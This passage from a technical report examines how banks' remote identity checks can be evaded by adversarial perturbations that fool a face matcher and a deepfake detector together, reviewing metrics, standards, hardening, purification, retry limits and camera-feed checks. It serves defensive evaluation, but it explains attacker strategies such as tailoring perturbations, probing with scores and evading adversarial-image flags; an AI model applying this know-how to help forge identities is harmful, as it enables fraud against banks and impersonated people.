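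The 2023 edition added a relative version, RIAPAR, which is IAPAR plus the rate at which the system rejects genuine users. A system that accepts 4% of attacks and rejects 6.9% of genuine users has a RIAPAR of 10.9%, as does one that accepts 6.9% of attacks and rejects 4% of genuine users. A bank may judge these two systems very differently. RIAPAR helps identify systems that achieve security by rejecting everyone, but a buyer needs to see both rates.

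None of these rates accounts for how an attacker computes a perturbation. The standard covers printed patterns and patterned glasses, but not injected images. A laboratory can use the same formulas for injected images, but it also has to report the perturbation budget, the attacker's knowledge and the number of queries. An IAPAR of 2% against an attacker with a single surrogate model and one try is a very different result from 2% against an attacker with full access to both models.

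ISO also warns that error rates for one set of fakes don't carry over to another, and that a different tester may get a higher or lower rate. Adversarial attacks make this worse, because a good attack is tailored to the product under test. A fixed set of perturbed images made against one supplier's models would make other suppliers' models look more secure than they are. To compare two products fairly, a laboratory has to give the attacker the same time, access and budget against each, and accept that the images will differ. ISO suggests assuming that the attacker always uses the best possible fake. For perturbations, that would mean using the strongest search available against both the face matcher and the forgery detector.

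### Adding the cost of each error

A bank that has measured its error rates still has to decide whether a safer setting is worth the customers it would lose. Researchers in speaker verification use the tandem detection cost function, or t-DCF, for this kind of decision. *t-DCF* (2018) introduced it, and Kinnunen and colleagues later reduced the number of settings it needs. It multiplies the cost of each kind of error by how common that kind of applicant is and by how often the system makes the error, then adds up the results:

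average cost = (cost of rejecting a genuine user × share of genuine users × their rejection rate) + (cost of accepting a casual impostor × share of casual impostors × their acceptance rate) + (cost of accepting a forgery × share of forgeries × their acceptance rate)

Suppose for simplicity that a bank gets no casual impostors, people who claim another person's identity without trying to imitate them. It receives 10,000 applications, of which 100 are forgeries. Rejecting a genuine customer costs it $20, and accepting a forgery costs $2,000. At a combined rejection rate of 6.9%, the bank rejects about 683 of its 9,900 genuine customers, which costs about $13,700. The cost of accepted forgeries depends on the joint pass rate, which is between 5% and 45% given the single pass rates of 60% and 45%.

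| Joint pass rate | Cost of accepted forgeries | Total cost | Total as a share of the cost of rejecting everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $10,000 | $23,700 | 0.12 |
| 27% | $54,000 | $67,700 | 0.34 |
| 45% | $90,000 | $103,700 | 0.52 |

The last column follows the practice of dividing the system's cost by the cost of accepting everyone or rejecting everyone, whichever is lower. Accepting everyone would cost this bank $200,000 and rejecting everyone would cost $198,000, so the divisor is $198,000. A value above 1 would mean that the system costs the bank more than rejecting every applicant.

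The t-DCF always produces the middle row because it multiplies the two models' error rates instead of counting joint passes. Kinnunen and colleagues give several reasons for treating the models as independent. The models do different jobs, often come from different teams, usually use different features of the speech, and typically learn from different speakers. The main reason is that assuming independence lets two organisations each measure their own model on their own data. The researchers acknowledge that the results may be dependent once both models score the same recording, and recommend checking this when someone has both sets of scores.

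That shortcut may be tolerable for ordinary spoofs. With adversarial perturbations, an attacker may have computed the image so that the two models fail together. A tester wants to know how often that happens, and the shortcut leaves it out. In the example, the shortcut understates the cost by $36,000 if the true joint rate is 45%.

Shim, Jung and colleagues (2024), in *a-DCF*, proposed a newer measure that avoids the assumption. It is a cost function that works for any design, whether the system has two models or one. *Optimizing a-DCF for Spoofing-Robust Speaker Verification* (2024) presents the formula with the same three kinds of applicant, but with the error rates of the combined system. An altered recording that fools both parts counts as one accepted attack. A bank could use the same formula for faces, with the joint pass rate as the acceptance rate for forgeries.

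Voice researchers have also begun to test adversarial attacks in a public competition. *ASVspoof 5* (Wang, Delgado and colleagues, 2024) describes the first edition to include them. Contributors generated the attacks and tested them on surrogate detectors, and the organisers scored both combined systems and detectors on their own. The attacks seriously degraded the baseline systems, but the entrants' systems did substantially better. A face benchmark built this way would fill much of the gap that the older face experiments left.

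Even a cost function that counts joint passes needs the share of forgeries as an input. *t-DCF* found little difference between detectors when attacks were rare, but at higher attack rates it ranked them differently from a standard error rate. The share can also change, because a criminal who finds an image that works can send more like it. A bank should therefore calculate the cost for several attack rates, not only last year's.

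### What current standards and public tests require

As of December 2026, neither the main standards nor the best-known government test programme requires a laboratory to perturb forged faces and count how many pass the whole system, though some come closer than others. NIST finalised its identity-proofing rules, SP 800-63A-4, in July 2025. The European standards body CEN published CEN/TS 18099, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, in November 2024, for an initial three years. An international standard based on it, ISO/IEC 25456, is still a draft (ISO, *Biometric data injection attack detection*, 2025). A newer ISO project, *Biometric deepfake attack detection*, will cover tests of deepfake detectors. The US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) tests products in its Remote Identity Validation Rally.

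| Standard or programme | Joint test? | Adversarial perturbations? |
|---|---|---|
| NIST SP 800-63A-4 | Yes for physical spoofs, no for injected forgeries | Not required |
| CEN/TS 18099 | Includes full-system evaluation | Not named in its scope |
| ISO/IEC 25456, 2025 draft | Attack must beat the product, but no joint pass rate | Not required, though a laboratory could include them |
| ISO deepfake detection project | No, it covers the detection component | Not named in its scope |
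| DHS rally, 2025 | No, separate tracks | Not among the announced attacks |
| DHS rally, 2026 expansion | Unclear | Not among the announced attacks |

NIST requires services that match faces remotely to keep IAPAR below 7%. IAPAR counts acceptances by the full system, so the limit covers matching and detection together, but it applies to spoofs at the camera. The requirement is also modest, since 42 failed attempts out of 42 with one type of spoof are enough to support a rate below 7% at 95% confidence.

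Services must test their software for detecting injected forgeries on "available attack artifacts" and on genuine media. A collection of ordinary deepfakes from the internet would seemingly meet that requirement. If a bank that buys identity checks from such a service asks for its miss rates and the kinds of forgery they are based on, the service must provide both. Adversarial images would fit most naturally in independent exercises where testers play the attacker, but these exercises are only recommended.

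#### The injection standards

Biometric Update's *EAB previews biometric injection attack detection standardization developments* described CEN/TS 18099 in July 2026 as the only formal specification in operation for showing that a product resists injection. It also reports that ETSI 119 461, a European standard for identity proofing, already requires injection testing. The US laboratory iBeta began offering tests against the CEN specification in June 2026, according to Biometric Update's *iBeta launches Injection Attack Detection testing against CENS/TS 18099* (2026), which gives 2027 as the planned date for the ISO version. ISO still listed its version as a working draft in June 2026, so the contents may change.

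The 2025 draft describes the attacker's task in almost the same terms as joint evasion. An injected face must look natural to the attack detector, pass any quality checks, and match the targeted person. But the draft doesn't measure this with a joint pass rate. The evaluator looks for an attack that works once, then tries to repeat it. If it works again, the evaluator rates how much effort it took. The attack counts against the product unless it needed more effort than the chosen level of evaluation covers.

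This approach is better at finding attacks that work reliably than attacks that work occasionally. If a kind of altered face gets through once in 100 tries, an evaluator who makes 20 independent attempts has an 82% chance of seeing no successes. A fraud ring that can automate its injections might find that success rate high enough.

The draft's effort scores suggest that a product might have to withstand a perturbation attack. Suppose two specialists need several weeks to develop the attack against a product with somewhat restricted access, and a competent person then needs a few hours to repeat it. They use ordinary equipment, public information and a photo from social media, and nobody supervises the session. By the draft's tables, this attack scores about 22 points, well within the range that a product must withstand at the middle of the three levels. That level requires at least ten types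 of forged or stolen sample and two injection methods, and the top level requires 15 and three. But the laboratory chooses the types and methods, and the clauses on testing never mention adversarial perturbations. At the lowest level, a supplier can declare conformity without testing the product against any attacks.

The draft also handles genuine users poorly. It suggests that an evaluator might refuse a positive result if more than 15% of them fail, a limit more than twice the 6.9% in the example above. Its full-system formula counts a genuine user as an error only if the system labels the session an injection attack. Read literally, this leaves out people whom the face matcher rejects, though a full-system test should count them. It looks like a drafting mistake, since the formula repeats the one for the detector alone.

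#### The US government tests

The DHS rally tested one part of an identity check at a time, starting with matching selfies to documents, then checking whether documents were authentic, and then detecting spoofs such as photographs, screens and masks, according to Biometric Update's *Remote Identity Validation Rally enters biometric PAD phase*. On the spoofing track, the best of 18 systems had an APCER of 0%, according to Biometric Update's *Identy biometric PAD, Incode and Microblink document validation among RIVR winners*. That is a good result for one component against physical fakes, but it doesn't measure how often a fake would pass all the checks together, and it doesn't apply to injected images.

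Biometric Update's *DHS RIVR results suggest most ID document validation disastrously ineffective* reports that, of the seven systems in the document track, one met the target for false acceptances, a different one met the target for false rejections, and none met both. The suppliers of those two systems could each truthfully advertise that they had met a government target, so a report should give both error rates together.

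In September 2026, Kimery reported in *DHS expands RIVR testing to deepfakes, AI-generated IDs* (2026) that the department was extending the tests to AI-generated documents and deepfakes. This brings the tests much closer to the attacks that banks face. To measure joint evasion, the programme would also need to perturb the deepfakes to get past a detector and send each one through the matcher as well.

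### Errors that make a system look safer

Some weak tests use the right measures and still produce flattering numbers.

- The tester tries one weak surrogate. A low success rate may then show only that this surrogate was unlike the product, since Mamede and colleagues found that far more forgeries got through when they could draw on many surrogates.
- The test contains only untouched forgeries. This measures how well the detector recognises familiar fakes. An attacker who alters the forgery has changed exactly the evidence that the detector uses, so a 99% detection rate on ordinary deepfakes gives no estimate for perturbed ones.
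- Each check gets a different set of images. A supplier might test the matcher on strangers' faces and the forgery detector on public deepfakes, then multiply two small error rates. But good face swaps are not strangers to the matcher. If it accepts 0.01% of strangers and the detector misses 5% of deepfakes, the product is five in a million. If the matcher accepts 90% of those same deepfakes, the real joint rate is somewhere between 0% and 5%, and it could be ten thousand times the advertised figure.
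- The denominator is unclear, as in Chen and colleagues' test of commercial services. Suppose 450 of 1,000 forgeries pass the detector and 270 of those also match. The match rate is 60% of the images that passed the detector, but the joint pass rate is 27% of all attempts. Exclusions cause the same confusion. If the software finds no face in 400 of 1,000 images and 60 of the rest pass every check, the joint rate is 6% of all attempts or 10% of the usable ones. The report should print the counts, so that a reader can work out either.

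## Strengthening the matcher and the forgery detector

A bank that finds its joint pass rate too high can harden the models, clean up images before they reach the models, give the forgery detector better evidence, or tell applicants less about why they failed. Most research tests these defences on one model at a time, but a change that strengthens one check can make the pair easier to beat.

### Adversarial training

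In adversarial training, a model learns from perturbed images as well as ordinary ones. Jiang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Fragile Reconstruction*, give the standard objective, which has one problem nested inside another:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y) ], with max |δᵢ| ≤ ε

Here θ stands for the model's parameters, x is a training image and y is its correct label. The loss is a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. The inner part searches for the perturbation within the budget that most increases the current model's loss. The outer part adjusts the parameters to reduce that loss, and the search then repeats on the adjusted model. The repeated searches make training much slower, and the model learns to resist only the kinds of perturbation they find.

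It matters which model a bank hardens. Suppose that training halves a model's sensitivity to every pixel. In the original two-pixel example, where a face swap matches but looks forged, the smallest workable budgets become:

| Model hardened | ε to pass the detector alone | ε to pass both |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Forgery detector | 0.20 | 0.32 |
| Matcher | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Both | 0.20 | 0.28 |

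Hardening only the matcher helps a face swapper, whose image already matches, because the hardened matcher keeps accepting the swap while the attacker changes pixels to fool the detector. It hinders an attacker who starts 0.20 short of a match, raising the budget needed from 0.26 to 0.34. Real training would also shift the starting scores, so the sizes of these effects mean little. But a supplier who advertises a hardened matcher should say which attacker it is supposed to stop.

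#### Do the gains survive new models and new faces?

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, tested adversarial training on five forgery detectors. (DUMB stands for dataset sources, model architecture and balance, the ways an attacker's set-up can differ from the defender's.) They trained every detector on FaceForensics++, with perturbed images making up 20% of the training set. They compared eleven training recipes that differed in the attacks and surrogate models used to make those images.

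The three attacks had a budget of about 0.035. One takes a single step, another takes several, and the third, FPBA, targets forgery detectors by altering frequencies as well as pixels. The table shows the average percentage of altered images that the detectors misclassified.

| Perturbed images in training | FaceForensics++, same design as surrogate | FaceForensics++, different design | CelebDF, same design | CelebDF, different design |
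|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| All three attacks, computed on the detector's own design | 1.1 | 20.1 | 59.1 | 60.8 |
| All three attacks, computed on all five designs | 5.2 | 6.2 | 57.3 | 57.0 |
| FPBA only, computed on all five designs | 32.2 | 25.9 | 49.5 | 48.9 |

Adversarial training brings large gains on FaceForensics++, and using several surrogates in training protects against attacks from unfamiliar model designs. These gains mostly disappear on CelebDF, where the two broadest training recipes did slightly worse than no adversarial training and the best recipe still got about half the images wrong. Random guessing would do about as well if the test set was half real and half fake, as the paper's balanced set-up suggests. The attack doesn't account for all of these errors, since the ordinary detectors reached an AUC of only 0.798 on unaltered CelebDF images.

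The label "cross-dataset" could mislead a buyer here. Serrano and colleagues computed all the attacks on surrogates trained on FaceForensics++, the same collection that the defenders used. In the CelebDF columns, the faces and forgeries under attack are new, but the attacker's training data is the same. This is worrying for a bank, because nearly all its applicants are new faces.

The 1.1% is also far from a worst case. The team made its test images once, using the original detectors, and tested every hardened version on them. An attacker with full knowledge would compute a new perturbation against the hardened detector, which the team did not try. Even without this step, 30% to 36% of the altered FaceForensics++ images fooled detectors of the same design as the surrogate when the training covered two of the attacks and the test used the third.

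Detection performance on ordinary images fell only slightly, if at all. AUC on FaceForensics++ went from 0.954 to between 0.943 and 0.955, and on CelebDF it rose by two or three points. This suggests that genuine users would be little worse off, though AUC doesn't show how many of them a detector would reject at a fixed threshold.

#### When the evidence is too faint to protect

Some detectors gain almost nothing from adversarial training. Jiang and colleagues studied detectors for all kinds of AI-generated pictures, not only faces. These detectors reconstruct an image with an image generator and examine what changed, because generated images tend to change less than photographs do.

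Adversarial training did not help the detector DIRE. Afterward, it classified at most 3.4% of perturbed images correctly, and its accuracy on untouched images had dropped to between 64% and 86%. After the same training, another detector, LaRE², classified 90.3% of perturbed images correctly when the fakes came from the generator FLUX, but only 23% to 39% with three other generators.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the failure to how large the perturbation is relative to the evidence the detector relies on. In DIRE, the perturbation typically changed the reconstruction error by about 90% of its original size, which left hardly any signal to learn from in training. The same may be true of face forgery detectors that rely on very faint traces. Before paying for adversarial training, a supplier could check this by measuring how much a perturbation changes the features that the detector uses.

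#### The price for a matcher

Kilany and Mahfouz report that adversarial training has made standard face matchers more robust but less accurate on clean images, because it distorts the embedding space. They don't quantify the loss, but results from place-recognition models, which compare embeddings to work out where a photograph was taken, give an idea of the scale. In *Anchored Rank-Adversarial Fine-Tuning of Pretrained Visual Place Recognition Models* (2026), three rounds of plain adversarial training lowered the accuracy of two such models on untouched photographs by 9.5 and 6.9 points. A gentler method lowered it by 2.2 and 1.4 points at the same stage. The most robust versions produced by the gentler method lost a little under 5 points and found the right place for 47% and 55% of perturbed photographs.

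That loss of accuracy might be acceptable for finding a street, but it is far too large for an identity service that must reject no more than 1 in 100 genuine pairs. It is also uncertain whether adversarial training improves security, since the attack in Zhou and colleagues' tests succeeded slightly more often against adversarially trained matchers than against ordinary ones.

### Compression, resizing and purification

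Cleaning an image takes less work than retraining a model. Most services already compress and resize selfies, and either step can destroy an alteration computed to fool the matcher and the detector.

Both steps can also remove traces of forgery, many of which are fine details. Amada and colleagues degraded CelebDF videos with no attacker involved. At the harsher settings, JPEG compression, blur, noise and block distortion each lowered the AUC of two earlier detectors by more than 20 points. A bank that heavily compresses selfies to remove perturbations may also remove the evidence it needs to detect ordinary deepfakes.

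Compression doesn't reliably stop the attack either. Chen and colleagues still fooled the detector on every frame after JPEG compression, which they attribute to the perturbation's mix of frequencies, since compression removes only some of them. An attacker can also plan for compression because it is predictable, like the blur that Carlini and Wagner defeated with no extra difficulty. The JPEG test doesn't show whether the compressed faces still matched anyone.

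Purification redraws the image. The usual method adds random noise and then uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to remove the noise, in the hope of removing the perturbation too.

When Jiang and colleagues applied purification to unattacked images, the accuracy of their three detectors fell to 62.8%, 51.1% and 53.8%, on test sets where guessing would score 50%. Purification had erased the small differences between real and generated images. On attacked images, accuracy also mostly stayed near 50%.

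A purifier has to keep the information that the next model needs. *Detection-Guided Adaptive Purification with Diffusion Models for Robust Audio Deepfake Detection* (2026) notes that purifiers built for speech recognition try to recover the words, while a fake-speech detector needs the subtle traces of synthesis. Similarly, a face purifier that preserves identity could remove the traces a forgery detector needs. A bank might therefore purify only the matcher's copy of the image and give the forgery detector the original. That would help against people who use perturbations to gain a match, but it could also help a face swapper whose perturbation had damaged the resemblance by restoring it, much as a hardened matcher does.

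#### Cleaning only the suspicious images

Kilany and Mahfouz describe a compromise in which the system purifies an image only if a separate detector has flagged it as adversarial. Genuine selfies then pass through unaltered, which avoids many false rejections, but so does any adversarial image the detector misses.

Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting Adversarial Data Using Perturbation Forgery*, trained a detector to spot adversarial images without collecting examples of every attack. They measured the noise pattern of one common attack, varied its statistics from batch to batch, confined the noise to parts of the image and added it to half the training images. They tested the method on both general photographs and faces. On general photographs, the detector reached an AUC of 0.993 against an attack it hadn't seen and took about five seconds to process 100 images. A detector based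 on a diffusion model scored about the same but took nearly seven minutes.

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, show how a detector of adversarial images can fail outside the laboratory. They cropped each image in three ways, recorded how the scores of eight deepfake detectors changed, and trained a classifier on the 24 changes. It separated adversarial images from clean ones with an AUC of 0.981. On a competition's full test set, however, it flagged many genuine photographs that had only been compressed.

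| Estimated JPEG quality | Genuine photographs | Wrongly flagged as adversarial |
|---|---|---|
| Below 50 | 556 | 87.2% |
| 50–59 | 618 | 71.7% |
| 60–69 | 469 | 43.1% |
| 70–79 | 823 | 23.0% |
| 80–89 | 1,091 | 10.5% |
| 90 or above | 2,445 | 6.7% |

Overall, that is about 27% of the photographs. Even in the best band, this check alone would flag 1 in 15 genuine applicants, and in practice the burden would fall on people with cheap phones and poor connections.

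Their second method examined a detector's internal features. It scored perfectly in a pilot with 100 images of each kind, but in the full test it detected none of the team's own 1,002 adversarial images. A third method measures how much a detector's output changes after light smoothing. It did better with one detector, reaching AUCs from 0.81 to 0.98 against four sources of adversarial images, but it also failed at a JPEG quality of 70. Kim and colleagues deserve credit for publishing these failures, because the pilot results alone would have misled buyers.

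An attacker who knows about a working flag can still try to fool it by adding its threshold to the conditions the altered image must meet, as Carlini and Wagner did with the detectors they broke.

### Giving the forgery detector the registered photo

Amada and colleagues' detector works on embeddings instead of pixels. Write f for the matcher's embedding, r for the registered photo and x₁, x₂ and so on for the frames of the selfie video. The detector receives two sequences of differences:

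between frames: f(x₂) − f(x₁), f(x₃) − f(x₂), …

from the registered photo: f(x₁) − f(r), f(x₂) − f(r), …

Suppose an embedding had only two numbers and Ana's registered photo gave (1, 0). In a genuine video, every frame might give something close to (0.8, 0.6), which has a similarity of about 0.8 to the photo. In a forged video, the frames might flicker between (0.8, 0.6) and (0.8, −0.6). Each of these frames also has a similarity of 0.8, so the matcher accepts both videos. But the forged embedding changes by (0, −1.2) or (0, 1.2) at each flicker, while the genuine one barely changes between frames. The detector can use the direction of these changes, which is lost when the matcher reduces each frame to one score.

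The two checks are now tied together. If the embeddings have length 1, the distance between a frame and the registered photo follows directly from the similarity s:

distance² = 2 − 2s

A swap with a similarity of 0.45 is 1.05 away from the photo. If a perturbation lowers its similarity by 0.13, the swap still passes a threshold of 0.316, but the distance grows to 1.17 and the forgery detector receives that change. A drop in similarity used to make no difference to the attacker as long as the swap still passed the threshold, but it may now count as evidence of forgery.

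#### How much each part contributes

Amada and colleagues trained versions of the detector with each sequence alone. On a mixture of five forgery tools from a Korean deepfake collection, the differences between frames gave an AUC of 0.942 and the differences from the registered photo gave 0.953. Using both gave 0.954, so on average the combination was barely better than the photo differences alone. It helped much more against one swapping tool, where the separate versions scored 0.936 and 0.904 and the full detector scored 0.975.

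The paper says that differences between frames are better for catching swaps and the registered photo is better for catching reenactment. But in its own results, the photo did better on two of the three swapping tools, and the frame differences did better on one of the two reenactment tools.

The choice of matcher made a bigger difference than either sequence. With an older matcher supplying the embeddings, AUC fell from 0.954 to 0.814 on the Korean collection. On CelebDF, which the detector hadn't trained on, it fell from 0.759 to 0.508, about the same as guessing. A bank that replaces the matcher inside such a detector in effect has a new detector, and should test it again. Longer videos didn't reliably help. On CelebDF, AUC was 0.793 with two frames and 0.759 with 64.

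#### Blur is not an attacker

Blur affects the detector less than it affects two others. Under the heaviest blur, its AUC on CelebDF fell only from 0.758 to 0.715. A well-known frame-based detector fell from 0.837 to 0.547, and one that analyzes mouth movements fell from 0.821 to 0.481. Both scored higher than the detector on sharp video, so its advantage depends on camera quality. A detector that tolerates blur is less likely to reject genuine users with bad cameras.

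The detector's resistance to blur and noise doesn't show that it would resist adversarial perturbations, because an attacker tailors those to the model. Take a crop of 112 by 112 pixels with three colour channels, which has 37,632 values, and suppose each value has the same small influence on the score. If random noise moves every value up or down by ε, most of the effects cancel, and the total is typically about √37,632, or 194, times the effect of one value. An attacker who chooses each direction so that the effects add up gets the full 37,632 times, which is 194 times the effect of the noise, without moving any value further than ε.

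Amada and colleagues tested the detector against six kinds of degradation but not against perturbations computed to fool it, so its resistance to an adaptive attacker is unknown. The detector receives only embeddings, so it can't detect a seam or an odd texture unless the matcher encodes it. An attacker with a copy of that matcher could use it to attack both checks at once. A bank can reduce this risk by taking the detector's embeddings from a second matcher, pretrained differently from the one that makes the identity decision. The attacker would then have to keep two embeddings steady, but the bank would have to run another large network.

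### One detector for spoofs and forgeries

Researchers have been trying to replace the anti-spoofing model and the forgery detector with a single model trained on both physical and digital attacks, an approach they call unified attack detection. Using one model saves computation, and training it on many kinds of attack might help it detect new ones.

Published error rates vary widely. *Paired-Sampling Contrastive Framework for Joint Physical-Digital Face Attack Detection* (2025) reports an average error (ACER, the mean of APCER and BPCER) of 2.10% in a challenge at ICCV 2025, a computer vision conference. *Spoofing-aware Prompt Learning for Unified Physical-Digital Facial Attack Detection* (Guo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports an ACER of 28.09% on part of UniAttackDataPlus, a newer and broader collection that covers 14 physical and 40 digital attacks. That was the lowest ACER of the six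 methods compared, but an older method had better AUC and overall accuracy.

The two figures suggest that a buyer can learn little from a low error in a challenge about how a method handles a wider range of attacks. They come from different test data, so they don't show that one method is 13 times better. A system with an ACER of 28% would also be unusable in a bank. It could miss 28% of attacks and reject 28% of honest applicants, or have some other pair of rates with the same mean.

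Guo and colleagues blame part of the difficulty on conflicting goals in training. Earlier methods adapted CLIP, a model that links pictures to text, using one set of learned prompts for all attacks, so an adjustment that helps detect paper masks can make face swaps harder to detect. Their model also builds on CLIP, but they gave each family of attacks its own prompts and added harder training examples, which together lowered the error from 34.9% to 28.1%. *UniShield* (2026) raises another concern, that many unified detectors learn superficial correlations instead of knowledge about particular attacks.

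Merging the detectors affects joint evasion differently depending on the attacker. Someone who holds an altered picture up to a camera now has to fool one detector instead of two. Merging does little to hinder a face swapper who injects video, because the anti-spoofing model was never much use against injected images. It doesn't affect the matcher unless the unified detector shares the matcher's backbone.

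Adding adversarial faces to the training data is sensible, but the DUMB results are a reason for caution about how much it will help. UniAttackDataPlus includes pixel-level manipulations among its digital attacks, but a single average across all 54 attack types doesn't show how a detector did on any one of them. A buyer should ask for a separate error figure for perturbed face swaps, with the perturbations computed against the unified detector itself.

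### Limiting what an attacker can learn

A bank can also leave the models alone and change what applicants see. The first step is to withhold the scores, because they would show an attacker whether each small change helped. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) found that attack success depended on whether the attacker could use the scores a matcher returned.

Hiding the scores isn't enough, since Chen and colleagues' attack on the commercial forgery detector used only whether its score was above or below 0.5. A bank should therefore return one decision for the whole system and not reveal which check failed. If the service stops at the first failure, the response time might show which check failed, so every reply should take the same time.

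This disadvantages honest people, who would like to know why they failed. Ana can brighten her kitchen if she is told the picture is too dark. The app can safely give such advice if it measures brightness and focus separately, before the matcher or the forgery detector has produced a result.

#### Retries

A limit on attempts hinders a search more. Half of Chen and colleagues' successful attacks on the commercial detector took more than 11 queries, and the opening stage alone uses about ten. A service that allowed three attempts would have ended the search during that stage.

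Genuine users need only a few tries. If the system wrongly rejects 6.9% of them each time and the attempts are independent, 683 of 9,900 fail once, 47 fail twice and 3 fail three times. Real attempts are less independent, but a tenth attempt is unlikely to help many people who failed the first three. People who still fail need another way to prove their identity, such as a branch visit.

Limiting the number of attempts per account does not stop an attacker who opens fifty accounts. A bank can also count attempts by device, document and claimed identity, and it can compare the embeddings of recent failures to find nearly identical faces submitted under different names. However, if the bank limits attempts by claimed identity, an attacker could use up the real person's attempts and lock them out.

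Limits on feedback and retries don't stop a perturbation that works on the first attempt. Before adversarial training, an average of 68.7% of Serrano and colleagues' altered FaceForensics++ images fooled a detector of a different design without any queries. The comparable figures from Mamede and colleagues were 7% and 20%. All of Serrano and colleagues' detectors were trained on the same dataset, which probably explains part of the gap. A retry limit therefore helps most when the detector is hard to imitate.

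#### Sending cases to a reviewer

When a face passes the matcher or the forgery detector but not both, a bank can have a person review it instead of automatically rejecting the applicant. This spares some genuine applicants a wrongful rejection, and it catches ordinary face swaps that match well but look forged. It is much less useful against a good joint attack, which is designed to pass both checks.

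Take the bank with 10,000 applications, of which 100 are forgeries. As before, the matcher accepts 60% of the forgeries and the detector accepts 45%, while the two checks wrongly reject 2% and 5% of genuine users. The bank sends every disagreement to a reviewer and rejects anyone who fails both checks. If the errors on genuine users are independent, the outcome is:

| How the forgeries' passes overlap | Forgeries accepted automatically | Forgeries sent to review | Genuine users sent to review |
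|---|---|---|---|
| As little as possible | 5 | 95 | 673 |
| Independently | 27 | 51 | 673 |
| As much as possible | 45 | 15 | 673 |

As the attacker gets better at fooling both models, fewer forgeries reach the reviewer, because a forgery that both models confidently accept is not sent for review. In the last row, the reviewer looks at 688 cases to find 15 forgeries, while another 45 have already been used to open accounts.

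Reviewing borderline scores closes part of this gap. If the bank also reviews cases where either score is within 0.05 of its threshold, an attacker who wants automatic acceptance has to clear both thresholds by that margin. In the two-pixel example, this margin raised the required budget from 0.14 to 0.19. It also sends more genuine users to review. When people can't see the perturbation, the reviewer needs other evidence, such as the history of failed attempts or the camera checks.

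A bank can find joint evasions that have already succeeded only among the applications it accepted. In the worst row of the table, 45 of about 9,260 accepted accounts were opened with forgeries. A random audit of 200 accounts would find one on average, so the bank would do better to start with accounts that later show signs of fraud and re-examine the selfies used to open them.

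## Protecting the camera feed and weighing real fraud

The face matcher and the forgery detector both analyze pixels that the attacker may have chosen. A service can also check how the image reached it. This check is especially useful against a perturbed face, because a perturbation works only if the models receive it in nearly the form the attacker computed.

### Why a perturbation usually needs a digital route

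Chen and colleagues and Zhou and colleagues all added their perturbations to image files. Even for spoofs, Zhou and colleagues altered existing recordings. To use such an image against a bank, a criminal would have to either inject it or show it to a real camera, on a screen or on paper, so that the camera takes a new picture of it, which is known as recapture.

Recapture changes every pixel. The screen alters the colours and brightness, the lens blurs fine detail, and the camera's pixel grid doesn't line up with the screen's. The sensor then adds noise, and the phone adjusts the exposure, sharpens the picture and compresses it. A perturbation with a budget of 0.05 moves each pixel value by at most 13 of 255 steps, so these changes can easily be as large as the perturbation.

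Suppose a row of screen pixels carries the perturbation +13, −13, +13, −13, and each camera pixel takes in light from two neighbouring screen pixels. The camera records the averages, which are all 0, so the perturbation is lost. A broader pattern of +13, +13, −13, −13 comes through as +13 and −13 if each camera pixel covers two equal values. If the camera moves sideways by one screen pixel, each camera pixel averages a +13 with a −13, and this pattern disappears too. Even broader patterns survive better, but they leave the attacker fewer values to choose independently, and people are more likely to notice them.

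Recapture also adds the glare and screen texture that an anti-spoofing model checks for. An attacker who gives up injection therefore weakens the perturbation and must also pass a check that injection would have made nearly irrelevant.

A search in December 2026 found no study that measured how much of a digital perturbation survives recapture. The closest figures, from Parlayıcı and colleagues, cover only realistic alignment and cropping. Those steps cut the success of a standard attack by more than half, but an attack designed to withstand them lost only about 7 points. Recapture should weaken attacks more, though an attacker could plan for some of that too.

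Requiring a real camera makes attacks harder but does not rule them out. PromptRiskDB's *Face Identification System Evasion via Physical Countermeasures* describes an exercise in which a team at MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, used a physical attack to make a commercial face identification service produce an error the team had chosen. Specialists ran the test, and identifying a face is a different task from passing a bank's matcher and forgery detector together.

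### Checking where the image came from

Joint evasion requires a perturbation δ that stays within the budget and passes both the face matcher and the forgery detector. A check on the camera or the phone adds a condition that doesn't depend on δ, so no change to the pixels helps the attacker pass it, however large the budget.

The results can still be related, because someone who is good at one kind of evasion may be good at the other. Here too, a tester should therefore count the attempts that pass both checks instead of multiplying the pass rates.

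*The Professionalization of Fraud*, a report by Entrust, which sells identity checks, lists four ways attackers deliver prepared images: virtual cameras, software that imitates a phone, submissions sent straight to the server, and hardware placed between a camera and a device. No single defence covers all four.

| Check | What a pass supports | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Virtual-camera detection | The video source behaves like a physical camera | Other kinds of injection, and anything shown to a real camera |
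| Device attestation | The phone and the app are in their approved state | Devices that can't provide it, and whatever is in front of the lens |
| Sensor-noise matching | The picture came from a camera that the customer registered | First-time applicants and new phones |
| Signed capture | Nobody has changed the file since the device signed it | Anything that happened before the signature |

#### Virtual-camera detection

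A website can ask a camera to change its resolution or frame rate, then record what the camera reports, what it delivers and how long the change takes. Physical cameras usually need time to reconfigure their hardware, while virtual cameras, which are software, often respond differently. In *Virtual camera detection* (2025), Kurmankhojayev, Shadrikov and colleagues trained three models on such responses from 30,000 genuine sessions and 2,812 sessions with a virtual camera, and all three reached an AUC above 0.9. The researchers work for Verigram, a company that sells identity checks.

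The camera's name would have been poor evidence on its own. In about three quarters of the attack sessions, it didn't identify the software, often because somebody had replaced it with an ordinary label such as "front". The researchers left the name out of the model.

The result may partly reflect which operating systems the attackers used. On Linux, 225 of the 234 sessions were attacks, while on Android, attacks made up less than 5%. Cameras respond differently on different systems, so a model could learn to recognise Linux and get many answers right without detecting a virtual camera. A buyer should ask for separate error rates for each combination of browser and operating system, and for virtual cameras that weren't in the training data. An AUC of 0.9 also means that if one attack and one genuine session are picked at random, the model will rank the genuine one as more suspicious about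 one time in ten. This makes the check more suitable for raising suspicion than for rejecting people by itself.

#### Device attestation and signed capture

In device attestation, secure hardware in the phone signs a statement about the state of the phone and the app. The server checks the signature against a key that the manufacturer vouches for, and it includes a fresh random number in each request so that nobody can reuse an old statement. A valid statement is evidence that the official app is running on an unmodified phone. It doesn't verify the face in front of the camera, so it would still be valid if someone held a photograph up to the phone.

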